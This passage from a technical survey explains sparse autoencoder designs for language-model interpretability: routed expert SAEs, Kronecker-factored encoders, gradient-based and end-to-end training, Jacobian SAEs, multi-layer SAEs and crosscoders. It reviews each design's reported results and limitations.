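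The multiplication in the last step allows the router to be trained on the reconstruction error. Picking the expert with the largest probability gives no useful gradient, but multiplying by that probability makes the reconstruction change smoothly with it. As a side effect, a latent's contribution depends on the probability the router assigns to its expert as well as on the latent's own value.

Training also has to keep all the experts in use. An expert that happens to do well early on gets more tokens, improves faster and then gets still more. To prevent this, the loss includes a load-balancing term,

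$$N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of the batch's tokens that went to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gave it. With 16 equally used experts the sum comes to 1. If one expert takes every token with certainty, it comes to 16.

There are two ways to spend the savings. One keeps the total width fixed and makes each token cheaper, while the other keeps the cost per token fixed and adds more latents. For activations of 768 numbers, the figures are:

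| Design | Latents stored | Latents scored per token | Encoder and router multiplications per token | Weights stored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense TopK | 24,576 | 24,576 | 18.9 million | 38 million |
| 16 small experts | 24,576 | 1,536 | 1.19 million | 38 million |
| 8 full-size experts | 196,608 | 24,576 | 18.9 million | 302 million |

The router itself is cheap. With 16 experts it adds 12,288 multiplications to the 1.18 million of the chosen encoder.

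Small experts also reduce working memory, because the SAE holds only 1,536 latent values per token. But they don't reduce storage, because every expert's weights must be kept, along with any values the optimiser records for each weight. Eight full-size experts need eight times the storage of the dense dictionary, which may be too much for the available hardware.

On GPT-2 Small, Switch SAEs reached a similar reconstruction error to dense TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute. Their error was higher at equal width, so a Switch SAE with 16 experts needs extra latents to match a dense SAE, and these use up part of the sixteenfold saving in compute. The results were weaker on the outputs of GPT-2's MLP and attention blocks than on its residual stream. Mudide and colleagues found the latents about as interpretable as those of other designs.

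### Why experts learn the same thing twice

Between 5% and 10% of the latents in a Switch SAE were near-duplicates of others. Some duplication is unavoidable when each token goes to only one expert. If the router sends recipes to one expert and court rulings to another, both experts need a latent for plural nouns. Suppose 16 experts with 1,536 latents each all need the same 100 features. They use 1,600 latents in total for those features instead of 100, and the 1,500 extra copies make up about 6% of the dictionary.

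For interpretability, the fact that each copy covers only part of the feature may matter more than the wasted space. The latent in the recipe expert fires only on plural nouns in recipes, so anyone using it to detect plurals would miss them everywhere else. The "starts with S" latent has a similar gap when it misses "short", but here the router causes the gaps. In a forum discussion, Mudide agreed that routing to a single expert forces redundancy and described the design as mainly a proof of concept.

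The obvious remedy is to activate more than one expert, so that one can hold common features and another the vocabulary of a topic. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this in a design called Scale SAE. The router activates between 2 and 16 experts, and the model keeps $k$ latents in total across them. The output is the sum of the experts' reconstructions, weighted by the router's probabilities. The model selects the latents before this weighting, so a selected latent can still contribute very little if the router gives its expert a low probability.

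Their second change, feature scaling, exaggerates the differences between latents in the same expert. Write $\overline{W}$ for the average of an expert's encoder directions. The expert then uses

$$\widehat{W} = \overline{W} + (1+\omega)\,(W - \overline{W})$$

where $\omega$ is a learned number. In an expert with just two latents whose encoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, doubling the deviations from the average ($\omega = 1$) brings the similarity down to 0.65. In training, $\omega$ always settled at a positive value, and it grew with the number of active experts. The encoder could have learned the same final weights without this formula, so the benefit must come from how training proceeds.

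Xu and colleagues trained their dictionaries at layer 8 of GPT-2. They report 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than earlier mixture-of-experts SAEs. They count a latent as redundant if its cosine similarity to another exceeds 0.9. Most of the improvement in error came from activating a second expert. Dictionaries with one active expert trained unstably and reconstructed poorly, while those with two or more performed about equally well, except that 16 experts did worse at low L0. Feature scaling largely fixed this, reducing the 16-expert version's error by 10.9% on average. At an L0 of 16, it also more than halved the share of redundant latents.

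At an L0 of 32, 64 and 128, Scale SAE's error was 37%, 42% and 43% below that of the best alternative, but the dense SAEs in the comparison were much narrower than anyone would normally use on GPT-2. Xu and colleagues gave every design the same number of latents to score per token, so the dense SAEs had only 768 latents, no more than the activation has dimensions, while Scale SAE had 24,576 in total. The test shows that routing makes good use of a very small number of scored latents, but not that Scale SAE can replace a dense dictionary of ordinary width.

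The models compared also didn't use quite equal compute. In the version with 256 experts, eight of them active, the router scores all 256, which adds a third to the compute needed for encoding. The reconstruction error was much lower, but the effect on GPT-2's predictions, measured on biomedical questions, was close to that of the 768-latent TopK SAE.

The two teams also disagree about the Switch SAE. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a Switch SAE with 32 experts and 32 times as many latents as the small TopK SAE failed to beat it, whereas Mudide and colleagues found that the Switch SAE had a clear advantage at equal compute. Xu and colleagues attribute their result to redundancy. But if only 5 to 10% of the latents are near-duplicates, removing them would free at most a tenth of the dictionary, which is far too little to explain why a dictionary 32 times as wide did no better. The instability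 they saw with one active expert seems a more likely cause.

### Do the experts specialise in anything?

An expert that handled legal language, for example, would be useful in itself, because a person could inspect that part of the dictionary and ignore the rest. But no term in the loss rewards dividing the dictionary by topic. The router learns whatever division lowers the reconstruction error, while the load-balancing term pushes it toward groups of equal size, even though topics vary in size.

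Xu and colleagues used 1,500 past-tense verbs to test whether experts specialise. A few experts handled most of the verbs when several were active at once, but the verbs were spread widely when only one was active. The concentration in the first case suggests that the router groups similar words, but it doesn't show what else those experts handle.

Their example of a single token is more informative. Eight experts were active on "apples" in a sentence about loving apples and hating oranges. Expert 0 supplied latents for plural nouns, countable nouns, plants and fruits. Expert 50 supplied two latents for Apple the company, expert 61 one for words ending in "s", and expert 53 one with no clear meaning. Most of these latents are easy to name, but the experts are harder, since expert 0 covers both grammar and botany and expert 50 has two latents for the same concept. Xu and colleagues acknowledge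 that specialisation remains imperfect. Scale SAE got better automated interpretability scores than the other designs, but those scores rate latents, not experts, and the dense alternatives again had only 768 latents.

The experts inside language models seem to specialise more clearly. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) splits each SAE latent's activation into contributions from the model's own experts, and finds that these experts have narrow, recognisable specialities. It also describes earlier work by Herbst and colleagues, who automatically labelled hundreds of experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks.

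### Borrowing the model's router

If a model already routes tokens among its experts sensibly, an SAE could reuse that routing instead of having its own router. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, tried this on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a Google model that sends each token through eight of 128 experts. They gave each expert a dictionary of 512 latents, which is active only when the model uses that expert and keeps at most four latents per token. For each token, 4,096 of the 65,536 latents are therefore candidates, and at most 32 are active.

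They compared this layout with three others, training all four on the same 10 million tokens at the fifteenth of the model's 30 blocks. Two of the others choose the dictionary by the router's ranking, using one for its first-choice expert, another for its second, and so on, regardless of which experts those are. The third keeps 128 dictionaries but shuffles which experts they are assigned to for every text.

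| What decides the dictionary | Latents stored | Candidates per token | Variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 |
| Rank, wide dictionaries | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 |
| Rank, narrow dictionaries | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 |
| Shuffled expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 |

The model's own division outperformed even a layout with 16 times as many candidates. Its lead was larger when the dictionaries had to predict each expert's output from its input, where it scored 0.432 and the best alternative scored 0.371. The lead was consistent across three random seeds.

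Some of the advantage exists before any training, because each expert can write to at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions, so knowing the expert narrows down the possible outputs. Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much this contributes. They also didn't compare the model's own router with a learned one, so the experiment doesn't show that using the model's router beats learning one, as the Switch SAE does. The training run was also very short, at 10 million tokens, and the wide dictionaries may not have had time to catch up.

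The expert-based SAE scored a sixteenth as many latents as the wide one, but training it took 10 to 12% more processor time. Bistras and Johnson suspect that the extra time went on sorting tokens by expert, running many small matrix multiplications, and the optimiser, which still has to update every weight. GPUs and similar chips are most efficient at one large multiplication, so reducing the arithmetic saves time only if the program is written to exploit the reduction. This caveat applies to all the compute estimates in this section. Bistras and Johnson have not yet tested whether the latents are interpretable or how often the dictionaries duplicate one another.

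### A cheaper encoder without a router

KronSAE, from Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the whole dictionary available to every token and makes the scores themselves cheaper. It divides the latents into groups called heads. Each head computes two short lists of scores from the activation, $u_1,\dots,u_m$ and $v_1,\dots,v_n$, and every pair of scores gives one latent:

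$$z_{ij} = \begin{cases}\sqrt{u_i v_j} & \text{if } u_i > 0 \text{ and } v_j > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A latent can therefore fire only if both of its scores are positive, which works like a logical AND. The square root keeps the values on the same scale as the scores. TopK then selects from all the latents as usual.

With $h$ heads, $h(m+n)$ scores produce $hmn$ latents. A dictionary of 24,576 latents with $m = n = 4$ has 1,536 heads and 12,288 scores, so encoding takes about 9.4 million multiplications instead of 18.9 million. With $m = n = 8$, encoding would take a quarter of the 18.9 million. Larger lists save more multiplications, but more latents have to share each score.

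Halving the encoder saves less memory than compute. The decoder still needs a separate direction for every latent, so the total number of weights falls by only a quarter. The model also still has to compute all 24,576 latent values before applying TopK. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza Smith) addresses storage instead, using dictionaries that need fewer parameters.

Kurochkin and colleagues tested KronSAE on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. They could cut the encoder's computation by more than 40% and lose less than 1% of the variance explained. Setting $m = 1$ matched TopK most closely but saves no computation, because combining one score with $n$ others takes $n+1$ scores to produce $n$ latents. The main comparison also slightly favours KronSAE, since it shows the best result over many choices of $h$ and $n$ for each value of $m$.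 With JumpReLU instead of TopK, the new encoder explained 79.0% of the variance at an L0 of 32, compared with 81.3% for the ordinary encoder.

The KronSAE encoder can also be used in other designs. In a Switch SAE with eight experts, it matched the ordinary encoder in most settings and improved on it in some, so the savings from the two designs can add up. In a Matryoshka SAE, it left reconstruction about the same and made the latents easier to interpret.

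Unlike routing, this method seems to improve interpretability. Automated interpretability scores rose with $m$, and from $m = 2$ upward they matched or exceeded those of the corresponding ordinary designs. The individual scores that are paired to form latents often mix several meanings, and pairing separates them. One score responded to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual ideas. Pairing it with a score for regional terms gave a latent for geographical directions, and pairing it with one for spiritual concepts gave a latent for consciousness and spirituality. Pairing it with a vague score for specific names and abbreviations gave a latent for steroids and hormones, which would be hard to predict from either score.

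Absorption on Gemma 2 2B also tended to be lower than in TopK SAEs, while splitting stayed about the same. The AND rule doesn't prevent absorption, because a score can still learn to drop below zero on "short" and turn off the "starts with S" latent. But several latents share each score, and the drop would turn all of them off, so absorption may be less useful. An encoder made of ANDs is well suited to latents such as "blue square", so the rule might encourage feature composition, a drawback these tests would not reveal.

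## What changes when training uses the model's gradients or outputs?

Almost all the designs described so far learn from activations alone, so their loss doesn't measure how much each direction affects the model's output. Several methods add this information using either the model's gradients or its final predictions.

### Equal errors, unequal effects

If a reconstruction differs from the true activation by a small vector $e$, the model's next-token loss changes by about $g \cdot e$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. For example, when $g = (0.5, 0)$, an error of $(0.2, 0)$ raises the loss by about 0.1, while an error of $(0, 0.2)$ leaves it almost unchanged, even though the squared reconstruction error is 0.04 in both cases.

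Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that ordinary SAEs waste part of their dictionaries on directions that vary a lot but that the model hardly uses. The dictionary may therefore reflect the structure of the training text more than the network's computation.

In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to activations in GPT-2 and measured how much the loss changed. A vector's length predicted the change only weakly, and the effect could vary a thousandfold with direction. The estimate $g \cdot e$ generally predicted the change better, especially in later layers and for small changes, and SAE errors are usually fairly small.

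They also took differences between pairs of real activations. If the model represents features as directions, such a difference is a combination of feature directions. From layer 3 onward, the loss was more sensitive to these differences than to random directions, so sensitivity may help locate features.

Two other studies suggest that the problem is real but less extreme than comparisons with random vectors imply. Earlier work had found that SAE reconstructions disturbed GPT-2's predictions far more than random changes of the same length. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used a fairer comparison, the difference between two artificial activations with the same covariance as real ones. At layer 6, SAE errors disturbed predictions about as much as these differences did. The original random vectors were probably too mild a baseline because, unlike real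 activations, they were equally likely to point in any direction.

The other study, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026), examines 303 cases where one latent of a TopK SAE on Pythia-410M was switched off. It estimates the change in the model's predictions as $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta h^{\top} G\, \Delta h$, where $\Delta h$ is the change in the activation and $G$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to each direction. This estimate ranked the latents' effects with a correlation of 0.997. The latent's activation value alone also ranked them well, with a correlation of 0.896.

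### Choosing latents by their effect on the loss

Olmo and colleagues' gradient SAE is a TopK SAE with a different rule for choosing the active latents. Write $z_i$ for latent $i$'s value before the selection and $d_i$ for its decoder direction. The SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores

$$s_i = z_i\,\big(1 + \beta\,|d_i \cdot g|\big)$$

The product $z_i\,|d_i \cdot g|$ estimates how much the loss would change if latent $i$ were switched off. The constant $\beta$ sets how much this estimate counts relative to the latent's own value, and $\beta = 0$ gives an ordinary TopK SAE. The following example uses $k = 1$ and $\beta = 100$:

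| Latent | Value $z_i$ | Gradient projection $\lvert d_i \cdot g\rvert$ | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0.01 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 3 |

TopK would keep the first latent, but the gradient SAE keeps the second. The score affects only which latent is kept, so the second latent enters the reconstruction with its original value of 2.

Suppose the three directions are perpendicular and the activation is exactly the sum of the three contributions. Keeping only the first latent leaves a squared error of 5, while keeping only the second leaves 10. But the omitted parts could change the model's loss by up to about 0.12 if the first is kept, compared with 0.05 if the second is kept. The gradient SAE keeps the second latent, which reconstructs this activation less accurately but has a smaller effect on the prediction.

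Olmo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100,000 in their experiments. The average gradient projections they report are only about 0.00002 to 0.00003, so even with this large $\beta$, the gradient term counts on average for only two or three times as much as the plain value. Setting $\beta$ too high made both the reconstructions and the predictions worse.

The training loss is still plain reconstruction error. Adding the gradients to the loss tended to make training unstable and computationally demanding. The selection rule influences the dictionary without this change, because only the selected latents contribute to the reconstruction and receive updates. The autoencoder therefore has to reconstruct activations from directions that affect the output.

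### What the gradient SAE gains

The main experiments used layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. At an L0 of 32, 34% of the gradient SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK. Reconstruction error was similar, and the gradient SAE's added loss was slightly lower, especially at higher L0. Its added loss was also lower on larger versions of GPT-2.

These baselines were weak by current standards. The SAEs trained on only about 14 million tokens, a small fraction of the number used in the Matryoshka experiments, and a latent counted as dead if it did not activate for just five batches. Better training, with countermeasures like those of Gao and colleagues, might reduce the difference in dead latents.

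Steering adds a latent's decoder direction to the activation to change what the model writes. For each latent, the researchers found the tokens whose output directions best matched its decoder direction, then measured how much steering raised their probability. The average increase was more than five times as large for the gradient SAE as for TopK, and other tokens gained less probability. The strongest latents in both dictionaries had about equal effects, but the averages differed because the gradient SAE had fewer latents with almost no effect on their tokens.

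Three human raters judged 384 latents from gradient, TopK and end-to-end SAEs without knowing which was which. They found the gradient and TopK latents similarly easy to interpret. The typical gradient latent was more specific, firing on 0.24% of tokens compared with 0.43% for TopK. But more of the gradient SAE's latents fired on over 10% of tokens, and its decoder directions were closer to one another. Olmo and colleagues could not tell whether this closeness meant more feature splitting.

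### The need for the next token

Unlike an ordinary SAE, a gradient SAE needs $g$ to encode an activation, so even after training, the model has to run forward from the SAE's layer to its output and then backward. Olmo and colleagues saw no significant computational overhead on GPT-2, but the extra passes would matter more with a larger model, or for someone who wanted to encode stored activations with little compute.

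The gradient also depends on the actual next word, because the loss measures how well the model predicted it. For example, two texts might both begin "I fed the", with one continuing "cat" and the other "dog". The model's activation on "the" is identical in both, because it depends only on the first three words. But the gradients differ, so the SAE may describe the same activation with different latents.

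This limits how people can use the method. A monitor running while a model generates text would have to wait for the next word or substitute a guess. In finished text, an active latent may partly reflect the next word and not just what the model had computed. This could also improve the added-loss results, because the SAE's latents depend on the same word the model is then tested on predicting. The steering results do not have this problem, since steering uses only the decoder directions.

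The Fisher estimate described above uses the model's predicted probabilities, not the true next word, so a selection rule based on it would avoid the leak. It would still need the model's later layers. Gradients may also miss some important directions. Small changes to a real activation often barely affect the model's output, so the gradient there is close to zero, even when larger changes in the same direction have a strong effect.

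*Beyond Input Activations* (2025) uses gradients without changing the dictionary. Its method, confusingly named GradSAE, ranks an existing SAE's active latents by combining their activations with output gradients. In tests on three layers of Gemma 2 9B Instruct, masking the top half of the latents hurt the model more than masking the bottom half, whether the ranking used gradients or activations alone. The gap stayed large in deeper layers when the ranking used gradients, but shrank when it used activations alone. Attribution-guided distillation uses gradients to choose which latents a dictionary keeps.

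### Training on the model's output

Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAE drops the reconstruction error altogether. During training, the program replaces the activation with the SAE's output, runs the rest of the frozen model, and compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the original and new probabilities. The KL divergence is zero when they are identical and grows as they move apart. An error that never reaches the output therefore costs nothing. The true next word plays no part in this loss, and after training the SAE encodes activations in the ordinary way, with no backward pass.

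The obvious worry is that the SAE could produce the right output by the wrong route. For instance, it might learn a direction that the model itself doesn't use but that happens to trigger the right behaviour in a later layer. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a second version, which adds the average squared error of the activations at all later layers. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that disturb the model's predictions by roughly similar amounts:

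| Training target | L0 | Latents in use | Added loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation (plain SAE) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal L0, both end-to-end versions added less than 45% as much loss as the plain SAE did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the plain SAE a wider dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably improve it. At similar L0, the second version's latents were as interpretable as the plain SAE's.

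The first version did reach its output by the wrong route, since its activations at later layers were much further from the originals than the plain SAE's. It also learned quite different latents when training started from different random weights, so many dictionaries can apparently produce the same output. The second version largely fixed both problems. Its later activations were about as accurate as the plain SAE's, and its latents were similar from run to run.

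### Do end-to-end latents have stronger effects?

If output training finds the directions that matter most to the model, moving an activation along them should change the predictions more. Lee and Heimersheim tested this on Braun and colleagues' SAEs and found the opposite. Latents from the output-only version had the weakest effect. Latents from the second version had a weaker effect than the plain SAE's for small movements, but the difference narrowed for larger ones.

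Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end directions are spread too evenly through activation space. Olmo and colleagues put this hypothesis more strongly, as end-to-end SAEs using space outside the usual activations. That would fit with the inaccurate later activations, but Lee and Heimersheim didn't test the explanation directly and doubted how far it applied to the second version.

Their test also used only latents that were inactive in the text being tested, and a latent could matter a lot in the contexts where it normally fires but do little elsewhere. They add that comparing the SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs explain more of the model's behaviour with the same number of latents.

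### A short fine-tune at the end

Besides requiring extra passes through the model, end-to-end training rules out two common ways to save compute. Researchers can normally store activations, shuffle them, and reuse them for several SAEs, and they can stop running the model once it reaches the layer they need. Neither is possible when every training step depends on the model's final output. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) calculates that running the model could take up to 48 times as much compute for six SAEs at a middle layer.

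Karvonen's alternative is to train on reconstruction error as usual and switch to a combined loss only for the last 25 million tokens. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big)$$

For each batch, the program sets $\alpha$ to the reconstruction error divided by the KL divergence, so both terms count equally and the total keeps its original size. If the reconstruction error is 100 and the KL divergence is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 200. This matters because the ratio between the two losses ranged from about 50 to 1,000, and a sudden change in scale would upset the balance with any sparsity penalty.

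The fine-tune reduced the added loss by 20 to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 65,000 latents and 500 million training tokens, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at an L0 of 40, 80 and 160, and took about half as long. At an L0 of 20 it did worse and had not converged. Karvonen's full end-to-end runs combined KL divergence with reconstruction error, unlike Braun and colleagues' output-only version.

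In Karvonen's comparison, even plain reconstruction training matched or slightly outperformed the full end-to-end runs at an L0 of 160. Braun and colleagues had found a large advantage for output training at L0 values up to 300, but they used ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. Karvonen used TopK SAEs, which have less room for improvement.

Such a short fine-tune is enough because, as Karvonen found, most of the benefit comes from a very simple correction. A rank-2 adapter, which can change each weight matrix only by a combination of two patterns, captured more than half of the improvement. Adding a small linear map or a small MLP after the SAE gave about 60% of it, and adding either one on top of the fine-tune gave almost nothing more. So most of the extra loss that output training can remove from ordinary SAEs seems to have a common, easily corrected source, and is not good evidence that these SAEs have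 learned the wrong features.

The effect on interpretability was mixed. Fine-tuned ReLU SAEs improved on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on spurious correlation removal (SCR). RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others, such as its language. TopK SAEs changed less, improving on SCR and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) but getting worse on RAVEL.

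Full end-to-end SAEs did notably worse than ordinary SAEs on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, although they preserved the model's predictions about as well as the fine-tuned ones. Karvonen suggests that the lack of shuffling may be the cause, because neighbouring tokens in a batch resemble one another. However, increasing the batch from 2 to 32 texts made little difference during fine-tuning. Alternatively, end-to-end latents may describe the model's computation more faithfully but be harder to detect with these tests. For now, the fine-tune looks like the better choice for someone who needs accurate predictions, for example when tracing how latents produce an answer. There is much less reason to use it just to make latents clearer.

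### Making the computation sparse

Low added loss shows that a dictionary preserves what the later layers need, but not how they use it. If one SAE describes an MLP's input and another describes its output, each output latent could still depend on all the active input latents, making the MLP's computation hard to follow. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trains the two SAEs together so that each output latent depends strongly on only a few input latents.

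Their loss uses the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. The entry $J_{ij}$ gives the change in output latent $i$ for a small change in input latent $j$. To calculate it, the program follows a path from the input latents through the first decoder and the MLP to the second encoder. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

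where $x$ and $y$ are now the MLP's input and output. Both SAEs use TopK.

With 32,000 latents in each SAE, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token. But only $k$ latents are active on each side, and the entries for inactive latents are zero. With $k = 32$, that leaves 1,024 entries to calculate. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that calculates them with just three matrix multiplications, instead of a backward pass for every output latent. Training a pair of SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would take 66, so the Jacobian term adds only about 9% to the training time.

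On Pythia-410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large Jacobian entries. With a suitable $\lambda$, reconstruction and the model's predictions were only slightly worse than with ordinary SAEs, and automated interpretability scores were about the same. When $\lambda$ was too high, quality fell, and almost all of the loss was in the SAE on the MLP's output.

A derivative describes only small changes, so a near-zero entry could hide a dependence that appears with larger ones. To check this, the researchers lowered active input latents by 1, a substantial change given a median value of 2.5. The derivative correctly predicted the size of the output latent's change for 97.7% of pairs. Most of the relationships were close to linear, more so in Jacobian SAEs than in ordinary ones, so Jacobian SAE training makes the MLP look somewhat simpler.

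Farnik and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a model with random weights. The Jacobian was sparser in the trained model, and the penalty increased sparsity much more there, so Jacobian sparsity seems to depend on something the model has learned. This control is useful because, as they note, ordinary SAEs can get similar interpretability scores on trained and random models.

The method has not yet produced an explanation of how a model does anything. The researchers found the most strongly connected pairs of latents generally interpretable, but thought that explaining the connections properly was a subtle problem. Their version works on one MLP at a time, and only on the older type used in GPT-2 and Pythia. Most recent language models use MLPs with an extra gating step.

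### Does a latent have a consistent effect?

People who steer a model with a latent usually assume that the latent pushes the output in roughly the same direction wherever it is active. The latent's decoder direction is fixed, but later layers can transform it differently in every sentence. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs with about 65,000 latents each at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

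For every text in which a latent was active, they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the latent. They recorded the change in the logits, the scores the model gives every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. This gave each latent one change vector per text. If these vectors' average cosine similarity was high enough, the latent had a single consistent effect. Otherwise, the researchers looked for looser patterns, such as changes confined to a few dimensions.

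One group of latents came from RAVEL and was tied to facts about which country a city is in. The counts below include only latents with at least eight usable texts:

| Design | Latents tested | One consistent direction | Other low-dimensional pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14%) |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36%) |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30%) |

The other group was active during tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. In one task, the model had to work out from examples which trigger words went with which label. Removing nine of the group's TopK latents cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average. Despite such effects, only three of the 239 latents selected across all tasks and designs had a consistent direction, counting a latent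 once for each task in which it was selected.

This is expected for copying, because a latent that helps the model copy has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the logits should vary even if its role stays the same. The result for facts is more surprising, but the counts depend on the thresholds Hoang and colleagues chose, and they studied only one middle layer of one small model. Latents nearer the output have fewer layers after them to alter their effects.

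The finding also helps interpret the gradient SAE's fivefold advantage in steering. The steering test fixes a list of tokens for each latent and measures how much their probability rises across varied texts, so it favours latents that always promote the same words. A copying latent would score badly however important it was. The gradient SAE may therefore be better at finding latents that promote particular words but no better at finding ones that perform operations such as copying. Hoang and colleagues did not test gradient or end-to-end SAEs, which would have shown more directly whether either kind of training makes latents' effects more consistent.

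## Can one dictionary describe several layers at once?

Nearly all the dictionaries described so far take activations from one place in the model. But a feature that enters the residual stream at layer 3 may still be there at layer 10, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that each layer's dictionary can relearn it separately. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Two features are present at five consecutive layers, and the MLPs partway through combine them into a third feature, which is present at the last three. Separate SAEs need 13 latents to describe this (5 + 5 + 3), and most of the links between those latents show only that a feature persisted to the next layer. A dictionary shared between the layers could describe the same features with three latents.

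A model may also build a single feature across several layers. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, two neighbouring MLPs can work almost in parallel, each supplying part of the feature. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. An SAE trained on either MLP's output would find only part of the feature.

Two designs from autumn 2024 use one dictionary for many layers. A multi-layer SAE encodes each layer's activation separately, so a token gets a new list of active latents at every layer. A crosscoder encodes all the layers together and reconstructs every layer from a single list of active latents per token.

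### The multi-layer SAE

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained an ordinary TopK SAE on the residual stream at every layer, treating each layer's activation as one more training example. With $x^\ell$ for the activation after layer $\ell$,

$$f^\ell = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x^\ell - b))\big), \qquad \hat{x}^\ell = W_{dec}\,f^\ell + b$$

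All layers share the same weights, so a latent has the same encoder and decoder directions at every layer, but its activation value can change from layer to layer. The model's activations grow larger in later layers, and a plain squared error would give those layers more weight, so Lawson and colleagues minimise the fraction of variance unexplained instead. Training takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE for each layer on the same text, because the number of activations is the same.

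Most of the experiments used the Pythia models, with 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream and 32 active at each layer. On five Pythia models, the reconstructions left 8 to 11% of the variance unexplained and raised the model's loss by 0.40 to 0.57. On the three smallest, separate SAEs with the same settings did about equally well at their own layers. The design did worse on Gemma 2 2B, where it left 21% of the variance unexplained and raised the loss by 1.48, even though it was trained on two and a half times as much text.

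Latents usually didn't stay active across layers after switching on. For a given token, a latent was often active at just one layer, and that layer differed between tokens. The researchers had expected latents to stay active because the residual stream carries information forward.

They measured this with the variance of the layer at which a latent is active, weighting each layer by the latent's activation there. Suppose a latent fires only at layer 3 on half its tokens and only at layer 9 on the other half. The variance is 9 when pooled over tokens, but 0 for any single token. If the latent were instead equally active at every layer from 3 to 9 on every token, both variances would be 4. In the trained dictionaries, the single-token variance was only about 1 to 10% of the pooled variance, so most latents were much closer to the first case. The pooled variance was 54 to 88% of the variance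 over all latents together, so a typical latent fired across a wide range of layers over the whole sample. This second percentage tended to be higher in larger models, where activations at neighbouring layers are also more alike.

One possible explanation is that the model represents the same feature along different directions at different layers. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, which uses learned linear maps (with offsets) to translate each layer's activations into the form used at the last layer. Translating the activations before encoding them made latents somewhat more persistent within a token but did not change the overall result. The dictionaries also contained few pairs of latents with very similar decoder directions, so near-copies at different layers don't explain the result either. TopK may exaggerate it, since a latent that drops from 30th to 35th place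 between two layers counts as inactive even if its value hardly changes.

RouteSAE, a 2025 design, also shares one dictionary between layers but adds a small router that chooses which layer's activation to encode for each token. This avoids most of the encoding computation, much as the router in a Switch SAE does. But each token is then represented by only one layer's activation. If different latents are active at different layers, as Lawson and colleagues found, this leaves out much of what the other layers contain.

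### The crosscoder

Lindsey and colleagues give every layer its own encoder and decoder but only one set of activation values:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^\ell = W_{dec}^\ell\, f + b_{dec}^\ell$$

In a crosscoder, a latent can point in a different direction at each layer, but its value is the same at all of them. A multi-layer SAE treats features at layers 3 and 10 as the same only if they have the same direction, whereas a crosscoder requires them to occur on the same tokens.

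The loss adds up the errors at all the layers and penalises each latent by its value times the total length of its decoder directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \lVert x^\ell - \hat{x}^\ell \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert_2$$

Here $d_i^\ell$ is latent $i$'s decoder direction at layer $\ell$. Its length can vary, unlike in most SAEs, where it is fixed at one, because it shows how strongly the latent contributes at each layer. Including the lengths in the penalty also prevents training from lowering the penalty just by halving the latent's values and doubling the lengths.

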